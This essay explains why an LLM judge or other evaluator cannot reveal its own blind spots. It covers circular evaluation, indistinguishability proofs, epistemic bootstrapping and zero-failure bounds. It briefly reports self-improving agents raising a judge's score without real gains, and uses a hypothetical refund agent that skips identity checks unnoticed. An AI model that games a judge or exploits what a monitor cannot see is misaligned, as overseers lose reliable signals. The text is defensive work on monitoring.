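# Detecting an evaluator's blind spots when it is the only source of performance signals

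## Evaluators, blind spots and circular evaluation

The *target* is the AI system whose behaviour developers want to measure, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent that acts on a customer's behalf. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the target's outputs or decides which of them pass. It can be a test suite, a rule-based checker or a person, and is now very often a second language model, called a *judge*. A *failure class* is a kind of failure, such as skipping steps or inventing facts. An evaluator has a *blind spot* for a failure class if it flags those failures no more often than it flags matching correct behaviour. When every number about the target comes from one evaluator, no one can use those numbers to detect a failure class in its blind spot.

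LLM judges became popular because human rating is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots on open-ended questions, which have no answer key for a program to check against. It collected about 3,000 votes, mostly from 58 expert raters, on how six chatbots answered 80 questions, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. This result did a lot to make LLM judges accepted. The paper also found judges preferring the answer shown first or the longer answer. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked directly. The paper acknowledges that it largely neglected safety.

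Those models are long out of date, but researchers still routinely report agreement with people, which measures whether a judge ranks answers roughly as people would. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, complain that researchers far less often report what share of the real defects a judge catches, which is what matters if the judge decides what ships.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

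The vocabulary for this comes from medical testing. *Prevalence* is the true share of outputs that are failures. *Sensitivity*, also known as recall, is the share of real failures that the evaluator flags. *Specificity* is the share of correct outputs that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a target produces 1,000 outputs and someone with perfect knowledge sorts the evaluator's verdicts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
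|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 5%, sensitivity is 60% (30 out of 50), and specificity is 98% (931 out of 950). The evaluator gave the right verdict on 961 outputs, so its accuracy is 96.1%, but an evaluator that never flags anything would reach 95%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns about this problem especially in safety evaluations, where test sets are often lopsided and a classifier can look accurate by always giving the more common answer. The measure in its title, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives a much fairer comparison, with 79% for the evaluator in the table and 50% for one that never flags anything.

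Averaging doesn't help with failure classes, though. Suppose 35 of the 50 failures are invented facts and 15 are skipped steps, and the evaluator caught 30 of the invented facts and none of the skipped steps. Its sensitivity is 86% for one class and zero for the other, but the figures in the table don't change. The evaluator also reports a failure rate of 4.9%, close to the true 5%, because its 19 false alarms nearly offset its 20 misses, so a team watching only that rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

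Real judges can behave much like this. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 buggy student programs, and compared the verdicts with expert labels. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, and one that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These results come from one task and models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current judges.

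The meaning of sensitivity and specificity in these papers depends on which outcome each one treats as "positive". Jain and colleagues count a valid output as positive, so their true negative rate corresponds to sensitivity in the table above. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same choice in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, so their "specificity" is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches.

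All of these rates need a source of truth outside the evaluator. Medicine calls this a gold standard, a test that by definition makes no mistakes, and *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of the field, notes that for some conditions none exists. The table's rows come from the gold standard and its columns from the evaluator, so without the gold standard only the totals in the bottom row remain, 49 flagged and 951 not.

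### Random error and systematic error

Running an unreliable judge several times and taking a majority vote reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge misses a particular invented fact in three runs out of ten, and the runs are independent, a majority vote over eleven runs will catch it about 92% of the time. But if a transcript skips a step and the judge's instructions give it no reason to treat that as a fault, it will pass the transcript on all eleven runs. Systematic errors like this can be confined to one class of failure while the judge does well on all others.

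Part of a judge's error is random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with the pairs chosen to be close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Eleven runs were enough, on average, for the vote to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. Taking a majority vote makes it more likely that the result is the judge's usual verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

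Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges with human labels and found much less benefit from voting. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest judge they tested scored 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five, all worse than a coin toss. Extra votes added little because they nearly duplicated each other. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation between errors across repeated runs was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that every run fails on exactly the same cases. For the MiniMax family it was about 0.66 to 0.71, which is lower but still far from independent.

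In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector work, scores for the same outputs varied two to four times as much between three judges as across ten runs of a single judge. So the judges differed in how they score, and rerunning any one of them would not have shown it.

Newer models still have this problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of systems for which human votes give a stable winner, and measured how many verdicts each judge needs to pick that winner reliably. No sample size in the study was enough for Claude Opus 5.5 on 8 of the pairs, Sonnet 5.5 on 6, or GPT-6 Luna on 16. Two smaller models, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed on only one pair each and needed just 25 verdicts on the rest. The study measured preferences between systems rather than missed failures, and used human votes as a stand-in for the truth. Still, its results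 make it hard to argue that the remedy is more verdicts from the same judge or a more expensive judge.

### Three jobs for one evaluator

Developers often use the same evaluator to report performance and to choose between prompts or model versions, keeping whichever scores higher. In training, the judge's score can also serve directly as the reward, a use that *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes alongside ordinary scoring.

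When developers use the same scores to choose a version and to report its gain, they overstate the gain, because picking the top score favors luck as well as real improvement. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this by comparing the gain reported by an automated improvement loop with its gain on *held-out* items, which were not used in any choice. An audit on 64 held-out items had essentially no bias. A loop that used only 16 items to make its choices, plus that audit, gave a more accurate figure for its gain than an unaudited loop that used 64.

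Testing on held-out items removes the effect of lucky selection, but it doesn't correct an evaluator's blind spot. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore ask for two kinds of independence in an audit: tasks that nobody used for selection, and a grader that doesn't share the systematic errors of the judge that guided development. Of the 90 studies of self-improving systems that they coded, 60% met the first condition. They also cite a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while accuracy against hidden answers stayed flat. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the same risk for agents that revise their own papers against a related judge's score. The parts of a paper that affect the score can improve while the research itself does not.

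The third job is to assess the evaluator itself, which makes the evaluation circular. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests and require it to confirm the customer's identity before paying. A judge reads 50 transcripts and passes all of them. In 5 of them the agent paid without the check, which the judge isn't inclined to flag. To find out whether it can trust the judge, the team gives it the same transcripts with its verdicts attached and asks it to find any mistakes. The judge finds none, so the team records that it was right 50 times out of 50. In fact it was right 45 times and caught none of the five missing identity checks. Whatever made the judge pass those transcripts the first time was still there the second time. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version of this for any evaluator that cannot tell two cases apart. A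 colleague would have found the five in minutes by comparing the transcripts with the shop's log of identity checks.

*Circular evaluation* is evaluation in which the evidence for the evaluator's reliability comes from that evaluator, or from one that shares its errors. Many setups that look independent are circular because of shared errors. For example, a team might have a sister model write a labelled test set and then score the judge against it. If the sister model also fails to flag a missing identity check, the labels are wrong in the same five places and the judge again gets a perfect score.

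Some authors use "circular" for a related problem, in which one model both writes a text and scores it. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) notes that this can happen by accident when the writer and the scorer use the same underlying model or similar prompts. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on a University of New Hampshire site, describes the result as "clean, confident, high numbers" from a grader with the same blind spots as the system it grades.

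Using a model as a judge is compatible with having good evidence about that judge, as long as some of the evidence comes from another source. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) takes the strictest position on circularity. It argues that using a model's judgment to justify judgments of the same kind is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor calibration can fix this. This seems too strong, given that Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human votes, and Jain and colleagues compared their judges with expert labels. Unlike a circular check, such comparisons can show that a judge performs poorly, as the second one did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tries to test judges without any human annotation, but even its case for the method relies partly on agreement with existing labelled benchmarks.

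### A thousand transcripts and no flags

Suppose the refund agent runs for a month, and the judge reads all 1,000 transcripts and flags none. What has the shop learned about its agent?

One explanation is that the target is safe. The agent confirmed every customer's identity and followed every other rule, so a good judge had nothing to flag. The other explanation is that the evaluator is blind. Perhaps the agent skipped the check in 40 transcripts and the judge passed all 40. The expected number of failures that the judge flags is 1,000 times the prevalence times the sensitivity, which is zero if either prevalence or sensitivity is zero. The score sheet contains 1,000 passes in both cases, so rereading it can't reveal either quantity. Lee and colleagues give the extreme version, a judge that marks every answer correct and so reports a perfect score whatever the true accuracy is. There are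 also many intermediate cases, with a few failures and a judge that catches some of them. How far a run of zeros narrows these down depends on the judge's sensitivity, which the shop hasn't measured.

An evaluator with the 98% specificity in the earlier table would have raised about 20 false alarms on 1,000 correct transcripts. This judge raised none, so it rarely flags anything. That is equally consistent with an unusually precise judge and with one that approves transcripts whether or not they are correct. Because sensitivity and specificity usually trade off against each other, the absence of any flags gives the shop slightly more reason to examine its judge.

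Zhang and colleagues studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate that decides whether a conversation passes flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Most of that review relied on a single analyst, and the test conversations deliberately overrepresented the situations that the gate handles worst, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary traffic. In a set of 220 conversations from the same agent, the gate again failed none, although the language model inside the evaluator had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The gate did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the model missed a defect or the gate ignored the model's note about it.

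## Why an evaluator's own scores cannot show what it misses

A shop whose judge has passed all 1,000 of its refund transcripts might first ask the judge to reread them, rate its confidence in each verdict, or list the kinds of mistake it tends to overlook. All of this is more output from the same evaluator. If the judge misses a failure because it can't tell the faulty case from a correct one, a short proof shows that no amount of such output will help. Many real blind spots fit that description only in part, so the proof's exact scope matters.

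### Cases an evaluator cannot tell apart

Mahran splits an evaluator's work into perception and response. Perception turns each input s into a percept P(s), whatever the evaluator registers about that input, and the evaluator computes its response from the percept. Two inputs with the same percept look identical to the evaluator, so perception sorts all possible inputs into groups, or *cells*, which together form a *partition*. Mahran compares the partition to a grid ruled over the inputs.

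In the model, an evaluator's response depends on the input only through the percept. It follows (Mahran's Lemma 4) that anything an evaluator computes from its percepts is the same for every input in a cell. To prove this, suppose f(s) = g(P(s)), where g is any computation. If s and t are in the same cell, then P(s) = P(t), so f(s) = g(P(s)) = g(P(t)) = f(t).

The refund agent produces two transcripts. In the checked transcript, it confirms the customer's identity, pays $40 and writes "Your refund is on its way." In the unchecked transcript, it pays $40 and writes the same closing message without confirming the customer's identity. To save money, the shop sends its judge only the closing message. The two messages are identical, so both transcripts fall in one cell and get the same verdict. If the judge passes both, it misses the skipped check, and if it flags both, it raises a false alarm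 about an agent that followed the rules. Buying a more capable model or writing a longer rubric changes only g, which would still give both transcripts the same verdict.

Mahran works through a similar case, a judge that marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer. There are ten possible answers, and the reasoning behind each can be valid or flawed, which makes 20 kinds of solution. The judge sorts these into only ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed kind with the same answer.

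The lemma places no restriction on g, so it applies to a score out of ten, a confidence rating, a written explanation, or an estimate of the judge's own error rate as well as to a verdict. Corollary 14 states that if two inputs are in the same cell, the evaluator gives the same report about itself for both, so the report can't indicate that the inputs differ. If the shop asks the judge whether it missed anything, the judge will give the same answer after the unchecked transcript as after the checked one.

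A judge could still reply that it can't tell from a closing message whether the agent made an identity check, but only if it already knows that the shop requires one. This is consistent with the corollary, because the judge would give the same reply for both transcripts. The reply would alert the shop to a gap in what the judge reads, but wouldn't identify the faulty transcript.

How much the result rules out depends on how the evaluator is defined. Mahran allows it to be either the bare model, with its instructions counted as part of the input, or the whole deployed system, including the prompt template and any tools. Under the second definition, changing any part of the system creates a different evaluator, possibly with a different partition. This definition is more useful for the shop. Its current judge can't separate the two transcripts, but the same model might do so easily with a template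 that passes along the full transcript. Sampling the current judge repeatedly, however, adds no distinctions, because every sample shares the same partition.

The mathematics is elementary, and the preprint reports no new experiments. Once the perception map is defined, the lemma is close to a tautology, so the hard part is working out which inputs a real evaluator confuses.

### Faults that leave the view unchanged

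Some faults never reach the evaluator. The *view* is the part of the target's behaviour and its context that the evaluator receives. If a fault leaves the view unchanged, no evaluator that reads only that view can respond to the fault. A developer can test for this without knowing the model's internals, by writing down what the evaluator would receive with and without the fault and comparing the two texts.

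*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked errors in answers that AI systems wrote from retrieved passages. A user asked what it typically costs to add a second floor to a house. The system found three passages on the subject but replied that they gave no basis for a figure. A judge shown only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three independent runs. When the judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The same answer would have been correct if the passages had contained no price, so a judge that sees only the answer cannot tell the two cases apart.

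Kumar and colleagues connect this limit to the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Let F be whether an output contains the fault, V the view, and J the judge's response. If the judge works only from V, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with F, then

I(F; J) ≤ I(F; V)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the view can lose information about the fault but can't add any. If the view is statistically independent of the fault, the right-hand side is zero, so the judge's response is independent of the fault as well. The inequality also handles judges that answer partly at random and views that hold only weak evidence.

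The right-hand side can be above zero even when the evaluator cannot see the fault. Suppose the shop's judge reads the whole conversation with the customer, but not the agent's calls to the identity system. Out of 1,000 refunds, 200 go to customers who say they are in a hurry, and the agent skips the check in 40 of those. It skips the check in 16 of the other 800. If the judge flags every hurried conversation, it will catch 40 of the 56 skipped checks (71%) and wrongly flag 160 of the 944 correct transcripts (17%). Restoring the missing check in one of those 40 transcripts would not change the verdict, because the judge never sees the checks. It is detecting hurried customers and has a blind spot for skipped checks, though its rates make it look like a mediocre but working detector. If the agent began skipping checks for relaxed customers instead, the judge would miss nearly all of the skipped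 checks.

A judge's general knowledge can help in much the same way. A judge that knows roughly what building work costs may doubt a wildly wrong figure without seeing the source. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a benchmark with a correct label for each claim. Without the source, the judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587, slightly better than chance (0.5). They did much better with the source, so general knowledge was a poor substitute for it.

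The unchanged-view argument doesn't depend on the theory Kumar and colleagues build around it, which treats a judge as a regulator in the sense used in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. This independence matters because only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set in advance, and they acknowledge that most of the quantitative predictions derived from the theory failed.

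### A fuel gauge checked against its own readings

Philosophers have argued for decades about a closely related problem. The best-known example is from Jonathan Vogel (2000), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains it. Roxanne's car has a very reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked it and wants to find out whether she can trust it. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes, on that basis, that the tank is full. Since the reading matches her belief, she records that the gauge was right. She repeats this many times, finds that the gauge is right every time, and concludes that it is reliable.

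Her conclusion is true, but she would have reached it with any gauge. Even if the needle had been stuck at "full" while the tank ran dry, she would have recorded a success at every reading. A team that takes both the verdicts and the "correct" answers from one judge has the same problem, because it would record a success even where the judge is wrong.

Vogel used the case against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief amounts to knowledge, or is justified, if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial accurately, the gauge is accurate, and generalising from many cases is a sound way to reason. Because each step is reliable, reliabilism implies that she now knows her gauge is reliable, which Vogel took as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. Philosophers call her method *bootstrapping*.

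Cohen (2002), in *Basic knowledge and the problem of easy knowledge*, argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. On such a theory, they can collect facts from the source, notice that it agreed with all of them, and learn far too easily that it is reliable. A theory could block this by requiring people to establish a source's reliability before they learn anything from it. But they would need another source to establish it, and would have to check that one first too. The ancient sceptics knew this difficulty as the problem of the criterion and used it to argue that nobody can know anything.

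This kind of reasoning got its name before Vogel's example, in Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), which asks how someone might show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest way would be to collect a large sample of beliefs based on perception and find that, say, 97% were true. But to check whether there was a goldfinch outside the window, somebody had to look, or look at a photograph, or read an instrument. The argument is *epistemically* circular because nobody could accept its premises without already relying on perception. It isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, since "Perception is reliable" is not one of the premises.

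Alston thought better of such arguments than their name suggests. He held that if people can be justified in believing what they see without first proving that sight is reliable, then a good track record can justify them in believing that it is. But the argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too. He later conceded, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that crystal-ball gazing can be defended in the same way. If the ball is reliable, checking its record by gazing into it will show that it is, but this doesn't help anyone decide between crystal balls and eyesight.

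Philosophers still disagree about what exactly is wrong with Roxanne's method. Some think she gains no knowledge, while others think her argument is merely useless for convincing doubters. Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that fairly modest restrictions on this type of reasoning are enough to block the objection to reliabilism.

A developer can leave most of this debate open, but one idea from it is useful. Some philosophers think knowledge requires *sensitivity*, which means that the person wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. A developer can apply the same test to any check on a judge by asking whether the result would have been different if the judge had a blind spot. Roxanne's record fails this test. Draining the tank and measuring the fuel would pass it, as would comparing the judge's verdicts with the shop's log of identity checks.

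### Some reliance on unverified sources is unavoidable

The log is unverified too. It may drop entries, or the colleague who reads it may make mistakes. The shop could hire an auditor to check the log, but then it would be trusting the auditor. Mahran describes this as a regress of evaluators, in which certifying that one evaluator draws all the distinctions it needs would take a sharper evaluator that nobody has certified either. Alston made a related argument about belief. If we insist on proving every premise we use, and every premise of those proofs, we soon assume what we set out to prove, so no belief can meet the standard. He concluded that people can show some sources to be reliable only while relying on others that they haven't examined.

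This reply seems right, and it means that ordinary outside checks are still useful. The shop can use its log to test the judge without first proving that the log is perfect. This still requires trusting the log, but it is less circular than comparing the judge with itself, because the log records the fact that the judge didn't see and can contradict the judge. The objection that people make mistakes too is therefore a weak one against human review on its own, but it becomes strong if there is some reason to think that the people and the judge make the same mistakes.

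But the reply doesn't justify trusting a judge on the basis of its own scores. Alston's argument concerned what he called *basic* sources. A source is basic if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory and reasoning are basic. The shop's judge clearly isn't, since the shop can check it against logs, payment records and its own staff. We must trust something, but that is no more a reason to trust this judge than to trust the crystal ball.

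The problem is worse when there is already reason to doubt the evaluator. If I have good reason to suspect my colour vision, I can't restore my confidence by looking at more colours. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a failure even on accounts that are otherwise favourable to circular arguments. In Titelbaum's retelling in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne has no justification for believing either that the gauge is reliable or that it isn't. Developers, however, do have reason to doubt LLM judges, because the judges tested by Jain and colleagues let through so much invalid feedback. That result doesn't show that the shop's judge is bad, but it gives the shop a reason for doubt that the judge's own scores can't remove.

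The defence would be stronger for tasks where no outside source is available. If no person could check the target's work and the work left no record elsewhere, the target's developers might have to rely on a judge much as everyone relies on memory. They would then be trusting the judge without evidence that it is reliable, even if it agreed perfectly with itself.

### Where the proof stops applying

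Lemma 4 implies much less about a judge that reads the complete transcript. Mahran counts every route from input to response as perception, including verbatim copying, so a system that can repeat its input word for word distinguishes it from every other input, regardless of what the system understands. Language models can usually copy a transcript of moderate length. For such a judge, the checked and unchecked transcripts are in different cells, and it doesn't follow from the lemma that the judge must treat them alike.

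An evaluator that can tell two cases apart may still treat them alike. Mahran proves that this ability is necessary for judging both correctly, but stresses that it isn't sufficient. A judge given the whole transcript can pass an agent that skipped an identity check because the rubric doesn't mention such checks, or because the judge attends mostly to the agent's tone. This is a blind spot in practice, but the judge has the information and could use it if asked differently. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked directly.

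An evaluator's own output can sometimes expose its blind spot, although Corollary 14 might seem to rule this out. If the shop asks its judge to quote the line in which the agent confirms the customer's identity, the judge may find no such line and contradict the passing grade it gave earlier. This works only if someone thinks to ask. A developer who suspects that the agent skips identity checks can ask about them, but the method doesn't supply the questions nobody has thought of. Even the right question is useless if the judge sees only the closing message.

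Real blind spots are also often partial, whereas cells in the model have sharp boundaries. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) tested evaluators by inserting errors into answers and checking whether the score fell. One evaluator failed to lower its score for 14% of the answers with damaged coherence, 73% of those with grammar errors, and 91% of those made less comprehensible. The evaluators tested are old, and the exact rates no longer matter much, but this one still lowered its score for 9% of the less comprehensible answers. Because scores can vary from run to run, that 9% is evidence of detection only if the evaluator would lower the score of an unaltered answer less often.

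Mahran acknowledges that perception in real systems is noisy and comes in degrees, and leaves open whether the results extend neatly to that case. Partial blindness is easier to discover than total blindness. An evaluator that flags 9% of the failures in some class will flag, on average, four or five of every 50. A person who reads the flagged transcripts learns that the failure exists, though not how common it is. If the evaluator flags none, nothing prompts anyone to look.

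The corollary also leaves developers a workaround, because it covers only inputs that the evaluator receives separately. Mahran notes that presenting two such inputs together creates a third, which the partition doesn't cover. A judge that passes the checked and unchecked transcripts one at a time may immediately detect the missing step when given both side by side. This can work only if the judge receives the relevant part of the transcripts. If it receives just the two closing messages, which are identical, it can't determine which agent skipped the check, or even that one did.

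Comparing a faulty transcript with its correct counterpart also requires evidence from outside the evaluator, because whoever builds the pair must already know that one of them contains a fault. With that evidence, they could simply count how often the evaluator gets such cases right. A second evaluator that draws distinctions the first one misses is another source of outside evidence.

### What a judge's agreement with itself can show

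A developer can detect some of a judge's mistakes without knowing the correct verdict. If a judge passes a transcript and later flags the identical transcript, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. If it prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, it can't be right both times. Mahran's result doesn't rule out these checks, because they show only that the judge gives conflicting answers, not which inputs it confuses.

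Disagreement between a judge's runs gives a minimum error rate without any labels. Suppose the judge flags a particular transcript in a share q of its runs. It is wrong in 1 − q of the runs if the transcript contains a failure and in q of them if it doesn't, so its error rate on that transcript is at least the smaller of the two numbers. Averaging these minimums over all the transcripts gives a minimum for the judge's overall error rate. In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority, so at least 13.6% were wrong if every comparison had a single right answer. That assumption is doubtful here, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality.

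Conflicts between a judge's verdicts give a minimum for its error rate, but no maximum. If 40 of the shop's 1,000 transcripts lack the identity check and the judge passes all 1,000 in every run, its verdicts never conflict, so the minimum is zero even though the judge is wrong on 4% of the transcripts. The judge in the second-floor example was just as consistent, finding no error in any of its three runs before it saw the passages.

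Eyesight offers a parallel. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is randomly unreliable vision, which would produce so many inconsistent beliefs that we wouldn't believe our vision was reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the relevant alternative may instead be systematically unreliable vision, which we would still believe to be reliable.

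Consistency checks cost little, and a judge that does badly on them needs fixing or replacing before anyone spends money on labels. A good result is much less informative, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time is as consistent as one that is always right. If the shop compared candidate judges on self-agreement alone, a judge that passed every transcript would get a perfect score.

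## What zero observed failures allows one to conclude

If a judge passes all 1,000 of the shop's transcripts, the shop has a count of zero failures. Doctors often face counts like this. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, during the boom in endoscopic surgery. With a clean record, a one-line calculation gives an upper limit on an operation's risk, but it doesn't prove that the operation is safe. For a judge's record, the calculation also needs the judge's sensitivity.

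### The rule of three

Assume for now that the evaluator is perfect and that the outputs are a random sample of the target's normal work. If a share p of all outputs are failures, the probability that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With a perfect judge, 1,000 clean transcripts would put the agent's failure rate below 0.3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples larger than 30. For a sample of 10, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

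The bound means an agent with a failure rate above 0.3% would produce a sample with no failures less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the shop had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%. The bound also covers only the kind of work the sample came from. If the agent skips identity checks mainly during the Christmas rush, 1,000 transcripts from June are poor evidence of how often it skips them.

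### When the evaluator misses some failures

Now give the judge a sensitivity of s. A transcript gets a correct flag only if it contains a failure and the judge catches it, which happens with probability ps. The probability of no correct flags in n transcripts is therefore (1 − ps)^n, and the same steps as before give

p ≈ 3/(ns)

Only flags on real failures count here, so the bound still holds if the judge raises 20 flags and staff find that all 20 are false alarms.

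For 1,000 transcripts with no correct flags, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the agent's failure rate | Most failures the 1,000 transcripts could plausibly contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 13 |
| 0 | none | no limit |

The last column describes the transcripts the judge has already read, not the agent's long-run failure rate. If those transcripts contain k failures, the judge misses all of them with probability (1 − s)^k. The column gives the largest k for which this probability is at least 5%.

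Even if a judge detects some failures, 1,000 clean verdicts don't rule out any failure rate when its sensitivity s is below about 0.003, because the formula then gives an upper bound above 100%.

Observing zero flags limits only the product ps, though this is easy to mistake for a limit on p. For the coffee brand's ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues calculate from 0 flags in 100 conversations that the gate's flag rate is at most 3.7% (they use a slightly different formula). This bound is correct, but it applies to how often the gate flags a conversation, not how often the agent makes a mistake.

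Vets use the same arithmetic to argue that a herd or region is free of a disease when their test misses some infected animals. They choose a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection they want to detect, and calculate how many animals to test to be 95% sure of at least one positive if the disease is present at that level. The probability of at least one positive is 1 − (1 − ps)^n, where p is the design prevalence and s is the test's sensitivity. For a design prevalence of 1%, they need about 330 animals if the sensitivity is 0.9 and about 1,500 if it is 0.2. If every result is negative, they can conclude with 95% confidence that prevalence is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Because infection clusters, they may also set separate levels for the share of herds infected and the share of animals infected within a herd. A shop might similarly worry about an agent that fails often, but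 only with one type of customer.

### How far silence should change a prior belief

Suppose the shop initially sees a 50% chance that its agent skips the identity check in 5% of refunds and a 50% chance that it never does. The judge, which never raises false alarms, then passes 100 transcripts. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9, a failing agent would pass all 100 with probability (1 − 0.05 × 0.9)^100, or about 0.01, and a safe agent would always pass. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the agent is failing drops from 50% to 0.01/(0.01 + 1), or about 1%.

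If the evaluator's sensitivity is 0.2, a failing agent would get 100 clean verdicts 37% of the time, so seeing them lowers the probability that the agent is failing only from 50% to 27%. If the sensitivity is zero, a failing agent would always get 100 clean verdicts, just as a safe agent would, so the probability stays at 50%.

In practice the shop doesn't know the judge's sensitivity. If it considers 0.9 and 0 equally likely, 100 clean verdicts lower the probability that the agent is failing to 34% and raise the probability that the judge is blind from 50% to 66%. Even a million clean verdicts would only lower the probability of a failing agent to one third, because a failing agent with a blind judge produces clean verdicts just as reliably as a safe agent does. The shop could learn much more by testing the judge.

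A real prior would spread over many possible failure rates, and its shape matters a lot when the data contain no failures. With a perfect judge and 1,000 clean transcripts, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, matching the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for assuming very little, gives 0.19%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can conflict like this and recommends building the prior from the available information.

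Cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose human reviewers found 10 failures in 1,000 of the current agent's transcripts and none in 100 of a new agent's. A manager who compares the current agent's 1% failure rate with the new agent's rule-of-three bound of 3% will keep the current agent. The comparison is unfair because 1% is a best guess, while 3% is close to a worst case. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same objection to comparisons that mix the two methods.

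### Using probes to restore a bound

To use 3/(ns), the shop needs evidence about s from outside the judge. One source is a set of *probes*, test cases whose correct verdict the shop already knows. Here they would be refund transcripts that lack the identity check. If the judge catches all 30 probes, solving s^30 = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 0.905 on its sensitivity. For 1,000 clean transcripts, the formula then gives a prevalence bound of 0.33%.

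If the judge catches 27 of the 30, its sensitivity could be as low as 76%, and the bound on prevalence rises to 0.39%. If it catches none, the probes show only that its sensitivity is below about 10%. The sensitivity may be zero, so there is no bound on prevalence.

The 0.33% figure relies on two bounds, each with a 5% risk of error. Those risks can total 10%, so the combined claim has a guaranteed confidence of only 90%. To guarantee 95%, the shop can calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence, which lowers the sensitivity bound to 0.884 and raises the prevalence bound to 0.42%.

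Adding the risks is more cautious than necessary here. If the agent's failure rate were above 0.33%, the shop would have less than a 4% chance of seeing both 30 catches out of 30 and 1,000 clean verdicts, whatever the judge's true sensitivity. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three bounds generally gives a more conservative result than the stated 5% implies.

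A perfect record in testing can still leave a lot of uncertainty. *The First Positive* considers a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 results. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, or 0.02%. At that rate, a positive result for a condition as rare as the one in the example would be right only 1.7% of the time. The data are also compatible with a false-positive rate of zero, in which case a positive result would always be right.

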